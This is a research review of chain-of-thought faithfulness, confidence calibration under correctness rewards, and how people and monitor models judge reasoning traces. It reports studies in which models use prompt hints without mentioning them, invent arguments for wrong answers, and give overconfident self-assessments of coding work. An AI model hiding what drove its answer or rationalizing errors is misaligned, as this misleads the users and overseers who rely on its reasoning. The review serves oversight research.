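A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cue in the prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In a 2025 test based on their method, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it.

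Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead.

The questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, so these results may not carry over to harder problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection, that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint. Reasoning models may also be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found a substantial difference, but that comparison covered only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

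Models also give misleading justifications when there is no hint. When they contradicted themselves on Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions, they often changed the facts to fit the answer, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. But in a median of 18% of each model's contradictory pairs, only the argument changed, so differences in recall can't explain those contradictions.

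A model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, was given a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition that asks for every exponent $n$ for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example for $n = 2$, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that there were no solutions for any $n \ge 2$. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step clearly invalid.

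*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examined how a model's early preference might shape its reasoning, measuring that preference by the probabilities of the answers it gave without a reasoning chain. In the main analysis, which tested Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, stronger initial preferences went with shorter chains that contained more support for one answer and less argument against the others. When the model was confidently wrong at the start, most of the added errors came from chains that supported a wrong answer rather than from the model failing to follow its chain. These are correlations, and the chains may be shorter because easy questions need less explanation, but the pattern is what one would expect if the preferred answer influenced the reasoning.

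### When early commitment inflates certainty

A model that knows an answer at once can be right to feel sure of it, and it can still have good reason to check. How much a successful check should raise its confidence depends on how often the check would also have confirmed a wrong answer. If $C$ means that the check confirms the answer, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid C)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid C)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(C \mid \text{right})}{P(C \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

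Suppose a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in an answer, and its checks confirm 99% of right answers. If the checks confirm only 30% of wrong answers, a successful check should raise its confidence to 89%. If they confirm 90% of wrong answers, its confidence should rise only to 72%. If the model's preference for the answer guarantees that every check succeeds, its confidence should stay at 70%. A model that raises its confidence to 89% when its checks confirm 90% of wrong answers is about 17 points too confident.

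Repeating a check may add little, because a second pass through the same reasoning is likely to miss the same error. If each confirmation raises the model's confidence as though it were new evidence, the model becomes overconfident, because the answer it already favoured helped produce the reasoning. This could cause the belief entrenchment that the Martingale Score is meant to detect.

Most of these studies of early commitment didn't ask the models how confident they were. They show that models often confirm answers they already favour, but not how much more confident this makes them. Yoon and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing rival answers from reasoning chains.

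Reasoning that adds little accuracy can still improve calibration, as it did on Yoon and colleagues' factual questions. Scalena and colleagues note that the steps after the commitment boundary may adjust a model's internal confidence, which their test wouldn't detect. A model that settles on York in its first sentence could correct its confidence from 85% to 65% over the rest of the trace.

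## Does training for correct answers make models overconfident?

Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make a model's sampled answers agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and it discourages the model from declining to answer. Its effect on stated confidence is less predictable, because the reward doesn't depend on it. Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence has worked well in some experiments and failed in others.

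### What the reward leaves out

Most reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a question whose answer the developers know. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

When training rewards only correct answers, a right answer earns 1 whether the model was sure or guessed, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the same holds for any test graded this way.

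The reward also affects how often the model gives each answer. Suppose 100 questions look alike to a model. A is the right answer to 60 of them and B to the other 40, but the model can't tell which are which. If it answers A with probability $x$, its expected reward is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,$$

which keeps rising until $x = 1$. Pretraining instead rewards the log-probability of the right answer, and $0.6\log x + 0.4\log(1-x)$ is highest at $x = 0.6$.

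| | Best policy in pretraining | Best policy under the correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that answer A | 60% | 100% |
| Chance that a single sample is right | 52% | 60% |
| Chance that the most common answer is right | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement rate minus accuracy of the most common answer | 0 points | 40 points |

The correctness reward makes the model more accurate, but agreement no longer matches accuracy. Developers often add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If that model answered A 60% of the time, the odds of A against B that maximize the reward minus the penalty are $1.5\,e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would answer A 92% of the time, and a smaller weight would push this closer to 100%.

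Experiments confirm that this training reduces variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found fewer distinct kinds of solution after training in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. In one training run, the number of Python problems the model could solve in more than one way fell from 73 to 22, out of 128. Less variety doesn't by itself make a model overconfident, since a model can be right in the same way every time. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that, with the penalty in place, the ideal policy under the training objective leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged, so the loss of variety presumably comes from how training proceeds in practice.

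A narrower range of answers can also leave out solutions the model could once find. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts. The test had only 30 problems, so 2.1 points equal less than one problem.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, as training rewarded it for correct answers. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose steadily. The training improved accuracy, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362.

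### A reward for accurate confidence

Suppose the model must state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One can subtract the squared error of the confidence from the reward for correctness:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

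The last form is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then $p^2$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24. The type of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, the honest answer would earn about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is still less than the zero a deliberately wrong answer would earn.

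Kalai and colleagues propose a related rule for tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper gives two, which doesn't match its formula). Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$.

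*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the two ideas are equivalent in one sense. Rescale the test so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, and let the model answer whenever its confidence $q$ is at least $t$. Twice its average score over all thresholds is

$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = 2qy - q^2 = y - (q-y)^2.$$

The squared-error reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once.

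### The two rewards compared

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with each reward. One set of models was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed at least one necessary paragraph from two thirds of the questions, so the models often lacked evidence. Another set was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results on the kind of question used in training and on other datasets.

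| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
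| Mathematics: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The correctness reward lowered ECE on the kind of questions the model was trained on, but only because accuracy rose. After training on HotpotQA, the model's ECE equalled its error rate (0.37) and its AUROC was 0.50, as would happen if it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that its average confidence before training was about 93%. On the other datasets, the HotpotQA model was hardly more accurate than before, so its higher confidence made calibration worse.

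The confidence penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point on the trained questions. It also helped the HotpotQA model distinguish right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.69 on those questions and 0.68 elsewhere. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

The model trained only on correctness never had to state its confidence during training, so its poor calibration might be partly due to the unfamiliar request. Damani and colleagues checked this by asking it to analyse its uncertainty first, which lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without this step, so the reward mattered much more than the instructions. A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well as the model trained with the penalty, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA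 and 0.24 elsewhere.

Later attempts have had mixed results. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, though they tuned the method only lightly. The model's stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout their longest run, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the outputs a model produces during training, and a model that nearly always states high confidence rarely produces a low confidence level. Training models to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

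Such preparation can reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues added a short supervised phase to their mathematics training, ECE on other datasets fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also found that existing calibration methods lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy. Sampling a confidence number adds noise to training, so *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adjusts a continuous confidence output directly. With this method, accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and programming.

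Squared-error rewards have also been useful in forecasting. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *CALIBER* calls calibration rewards a current trend in research, but these experiments don't show whether the leading laboratories use these rewards to train their products.

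### Questions that have no answer

Benchmarks give developers another reason to train models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. This finding concerns incentives and doesn't measure how much training changes a model's behaviour.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models decline to answer when they should. One question in its 20 datasets asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. But both had learned by imitating another model's reasoning traces, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

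Tülu 3 provides a more direct test, because its developers released a version after each stage of training. The model got better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question during the earlier stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say when a problem is unsolvable. Some of these failures therefore seem to come from what the models have learned to report, not from an inability to detect that a question is unanswerable.

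Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, the models almost never gave that reply to unanswerable mathematics problems. In another run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

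| Model | Declined unanswerable mathematics | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The mixed training worked for the three larger models, although accuracy on 40 competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points for all four models. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so a 94% refusal rate could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions.

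Under the mixed reward, a model's expected reward for declining is the probability that the question is unanswerable, and its expected reward for answering is the probability that its answer is right. Declining a difficult but answerable question still earns nothing, so training with this reward teaches a model to recognize faulty questions but not to admit when it can't solve a sound one. This limitation may matter for the reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues found attempting obscure factual questions and getting most of them wrong, because those questions have answers.

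### When the majority answer becomes the reward

Developers don't always know the right answers to their training questions. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model's own most common answer instead. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, and every response that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. The researchers trained the model this way on the test questions, without using the answer key.

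Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained 1 to 5 points. The training also made models more accurate than their original majority votes, because the votes improved as training went on.

The method can also reinforce mistakes. If 60% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, that answer usually wins the vote. The update then makes that answer more common, so the next vote is even more likely to choose it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. More samples can't correct a wrong majority, as Wang, Wang and colleagues prove for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability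 of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Correcting one requires outside evidence, such as the tool-based checks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued this kind of training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 mathematics problems and tested it on others. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed.

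The reward for agreement rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. By then, an agreement rate near 100% was no evidence that an answer was right. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training.

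Training a model on its own text doesn't have to make it more certain. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) explains that if the training text is sampled exactly according to the model's own probabilities, those probabilities should stay the same on average. In practice, sampling software often excludes the least likely tokens. In the paper's experiment, this left only one token to choose from at 73% of steps initially and at 90% after five rounds of training. Each round removed some uncertainty from the text used in the next, without adding any information about which answers were right.

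### Why stated confidence and agreement can move apart

Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence, even when it rewards only correctness. DeepCoder-14B had an ECE of 0.222 on AIME problems, compared with 0.342 for the distilled model it was built from. Its accuracy was 11 points higher, but accuracy plus ECE, an estimate of mean confidence, was about 0.80 for both models, so the improvement came from more correct answers. For the larger Skywork-OR1, this estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.70, so its stated confidence probably fell.

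Stated confidence instead rose to nearly 100% in Damani and colleagues' model, possibly because the two kinds of model reasoned differently. The models in Zeng and colleagues' comparison had already learned to write long chains of thought before reinforcement learning, whereas Damani and colleagues' ordinary model averaged only 92 tokens per HotpotQA response. Exploring alternatives tends to lower stated confidence, and a response that short leaves little room to explore them. Since neither reward depended on stated confidence, training could change it in either direction as a side effect of changing how the model reasons.

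But the correctness reward acts directly on the distribution of answers. In the example with 100 similar questions, suppose the model initially answers A 60% of the time and states 90% confidence whichever answer it gives. A single answer is right 52% of the time, so its stated confidence is 38 points too high, while its agreement rate is calibrated. After training, it always answers A, which is right 60% of the time, and its longer reasoning leads it to state 60% confidence. Its stated confidence now matches its accuracy, but its agreement rate is 100%, which is 40 points too high.

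The squared-error reward doesn't prevent a model from learning to give the same answer every time. With honest confidence, answering A earns 0.6² = 0.36 on average and answering B earns 0.4² = 0.16, so the best policy is still to always answer A, at 60% confidence. Damani and colleagues' model hadn't reached that extreme. Its samples still differed enough for votes weighted by stated confidence to beat a plain majority vote. Althoubi found no such improvement with the confidence signals of models without this training. But if training did reach that extreme, 100 samples would all give the same answer, and the model's stated 60% confidence would be a better guide than their agreement to whether the answer was right.

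## What do people and monitoring models conclude from a long reasoning trace?

People usually trust an answer more when they can see reasoning for it, but in most experiments the reasoning barely helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Models that judge another model's reasoning or finished work also tend to be overconfident, though some do better when asked to look for flaws. A trace can still reveal errors, but people and monitoring models can easily mistake the trace and the confidence that follows from it for two separate pieces of evidence.

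### Longer explanations make readers more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6 for each model. Confidence taken from the models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

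A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The briefest version had only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Short explanations made people more confident than the phrase alone, and long ones made them more confident still, but people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone). Both figures are low partly because the researchers told the models how sure to sound regardless of their actual confidence, so the phrase carried no information. They did this at every length, so it can't explain why longer explanations raised people's confidence.

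These explanations were far shorter than most reasoning traces, and the models wrote them after choosing an answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, used reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its length made no difference. Their 752 participants predicted which job candidates a company would hire, first alone and then with the model's recommendation. In the second half, the researchers also gave participants a rating of each candidate's personality and told them that the model didn't have it.

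In that half, people agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version, and 81.7% when they saw a longer one, which added two more lines of argument for the same recommendation. The personality rating improved decisions in every group, but the gain was 18.2 percentage points without reasoning and 15.0 with the longer version. These effects are small, but they go in the wrong direction, since people had just received information that gave them reason to rely on the model less. In the first half, when people knew nothing that the model didn't, the extra trust made them slightly more accurate.

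People may also treat the time a model spends thinking as a sign of effort. Users did so in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their thinking, and some said they trusted the chatbots more as a result. In reasoning models, though, a longer trace usually means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Experiments that show or hide the trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them right and four wrong. The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions.

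| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, as an informative trace would. Their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right is stronger than these figures support. The study had so few participants that even the 15-point difference is uncertain, and most of the other differences could easily be chance. But people who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

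People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published error rates imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second, so finding a trace helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

In a larger experiment, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with help from a model that got five of them right. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning trusted the system more than people who saw only its answers, but they scored no better. Those who saw a full trace scored worse. That last comparison is less clear because the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its final answer. All three groups overestimated their own scores, and the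 full-trace group did so the most.

### When the advice is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to AI advice that is nearly always wrong. Their five experiments studied advice rather than reasoning traces, but they show how readily people accept a fluent answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the model would get them wrong.

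In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The effect was as large when the advice appeared automatically (35% without AI compared with 1% with it).

Only one of the experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence. Without AI, people were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average. With access to AI, they were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 75.9. Read as percentages, the ratings exceeded accuracy by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it. When people won or lost ten cents on each answer, access to AI lowered accuracy from 33% to 17% and still nearly doubled confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5.

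These figures show that people abandoned a correct judgment that they didn't know the answer, much as the reasoning models in earlier sections attempted obscure questions that ordinary models declined. The figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would fail.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Reading a trace more closely may not show how the model arrived at its text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they concluded that it depended on the removed one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which earlier sentence it depended on.

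People chose the correct answer 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were right on 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% of those about Qwen3-32B's. Spending longer on a question didn't help. The most popular answer was somewhat more reliable, but it was still right only about 40% of the time, even when at least half the people chose it.

The test is narrow, as one example shows. In a trace about how far James runs in a week, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model would have gone on to a different sentence, but it would probably still have solved the grade-school problem. So readers can't reliably reconstruct how a model produced its text, but the experiment didn't test whether they can spot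 a false premise or a wrong sum.

### Does hedging in a trace show doubt?

People are more likely to accept a model's answer when the model sounds sure of it. In *Seeing the Reasoning* by Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), 68 people judged a model's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast. They accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, and 91% when it had neither. A flaw in the reasoning had a slightly smaller effect, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%.

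A confident tone may also discourage checking. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, introduced errors into models' reasoning about moral scenarios and tested 800 people. A confident tone made people scrutinize the reasoning less but hardly changed their agreement with the answer or their reported trust. A survey that measures only reported trust could therefore miss the effect.

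This attention to tone would be useful if models hedged when they were unsure. To test that, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with measures of the model's internal confidence. One comparison took two ordinary models and versions of them fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

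| Ordinary → reasoning version | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from token probabilities | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 800 → 8,100 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less sure, but their internal confidence rose in one case and fell only a little in the other. A second internal measure, based partly on the models' hidden activity, rose slightly in both. The models were trained on another model's traces, so they may have copied its cautious phrasing without the reasons behind it. Asking reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference.

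Hedging is related to token probabilities, however. Across traces, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.631 with confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.104 with how consistently the model wrote the same steps when resampled. The first figure fits Devic and colleagues' explanation of why long traces signal errors, because words such as "maybe" tend to appear where many continuations are likely. Hedges may therefore reflect uncertainty about what to write next more than doubt about the answer.

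The wording also became somewhat more cautious on harder questions. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 86.9% on competition mathematics to 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.753 to 0.545. Decisiveness needn't match accuracy exactly, because it is averaged over all the steps, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain many sound steps. But a reader who judged QwQ's chances of being right by its tone would greatly overestimate them on the harder test.

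*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that reasoning models write more hesitation, searching and correction than ordinary models, but that the increase isn't concentrated in the behaviours most associated with correct reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed hedging phrases from a chain of thought, the model became better at ranking its answers.

### A second model as the reader

A fluent justification can sway both people and monitoring models. Mei and colleagues tested whether a model can judge its own reasoning better when a fresh copy of it reads the trace. The copy had to state a new confidence in the original answer but couldn't change that answer. One prompt was neutral, another asked the copy to find flaws, and a third also asked for flaws but withheld the model's original stated confidence.

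With the neutral prompt, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly, and more of the confidence estimates fell between 85% and 100%. The two critical prompts lowered the average error, most of all on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, especially with the critical prompts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. An overseer therefore can't assume that a second reading will make a model more cautious, even when the prompt asks for criticism.

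An overconfident model can lower its ECE just by stating less confidence in every answer, so the improvements don't show that the copies found real flaws. Checking whether confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones would show whether the critical reading added information.

### Agents' confidence in finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, checked this for coding agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. The agents attempted 100 software problems, most of which required changes to several files. At different stages, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but couldn't run it.

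| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Three quarters through | After reading the finished code | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

For all three models, the average estimate was lower during the work than before it, and it rose again once the reviewer saw the finished code. Neither change was closely related to whether the attempt succeeded. Confidence fell by similar amounts in attempts that later succeeded and in those that failed. The estimates made after the work had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, slightly worse than those made before it (0.53 to 0.64), though with 100 tasks the differences aren't statistically significant.

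Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't look up. The agent that reviewed the finished code found that the logic "seems sound" and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the code failed.

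Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates dropped by about the same amount whether the code worked or not (11 and 12 points), so the prompt made the model less confident but no better at telling working code from broken code. For Gemini, estimates dropped by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and for Claude by 16 and 8. These gaps suggest that Gemini and Claude found some real bugs, but neither gap is statistically significant.

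The reviewers in the final stage judged the code, not the trace behind it, and newer models may succeed more often at such tasks. But the same problem arises whenever an agent reports that it has finished a long job, because the agent is assessing its own work.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer who reads a trace often sees an answer, an argument for it and a high stated confidence in it. All three come from one model, so a single mistake can produce them all. When Qwen3-14B named York as the UK's first European City of Culture, its reasoning, its 85% confidence and its answer probably all came from the same error in recall.

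Let $T$ mean that the trace is persuasive and $S$ that the model states high confidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid T, S)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid T, S)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(T \mid \text{right})}{P(T \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(S \mid T, \text{right})}{P(S \mid T, \text{wrong})}.$$

The last factor measures how much evidence the stated confidence adds once the overseer has read the trace. If the model states high confidence after every persuasive trace, whether the answer is right or wrong, this factor is 1 and the stated confidence adds no evidence.

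Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that the trace is persuasive for 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A persuasive trace should raise an overseer's confidence in the answer from 60% to 69%. If high stated confidence always accompanies a persuasive trace, the overseer's confidence should stay at 69%. An overseer who treats the stated confidence as a second, independent sign of the same strength would reach 77%. If the overseer also counted a summary of the trace, the model's check of its own work and a second reading by a copy of the model as independent signs of that strength, they would reach 92% without any new evidence.

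In practice, stated confidence often carries some information beyond the trace, so the last factor may be somewhat above 1, but it is still a mistake to give every signal full weight.

Asking different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues had three models forecast success or failure before the work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. That is lower than any model's success rate, presumably because a shared forecast of success counted as right only if all three attempts succeeded. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

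### What readers can still learn from a trace

Traces are of little use to an overseer unless they affect what a model does, and there is evidence that they do. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three open reasoning models and concluded that the traces influence the outputs. A trace can also contain information that the final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Some answers broke off early, which may have inflated the first figure, but the difference is very large.

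The faithfulness tests in an earlier section showed that traces don't reveal every influence on a model's answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found in more than 9,000 further tests on 11 models that models almost never mentioned hints spontaneously but reported noticing them when asked. Requiring models to report hints made them also report hints that didn't exist, and their accuracy fell.

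Traces can help people judge answers, too. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. Sun and colleagues' participants trusted flawed reasoning less than sound reasoning, and many described checking the steps for errors or missing facts. Several became wary when the reasoning didn't match the answer. Monitoring models do better on some tasks than on others. Boppana and colleagues' monitor roughly matched a probe of DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions, but not on general exam questions.

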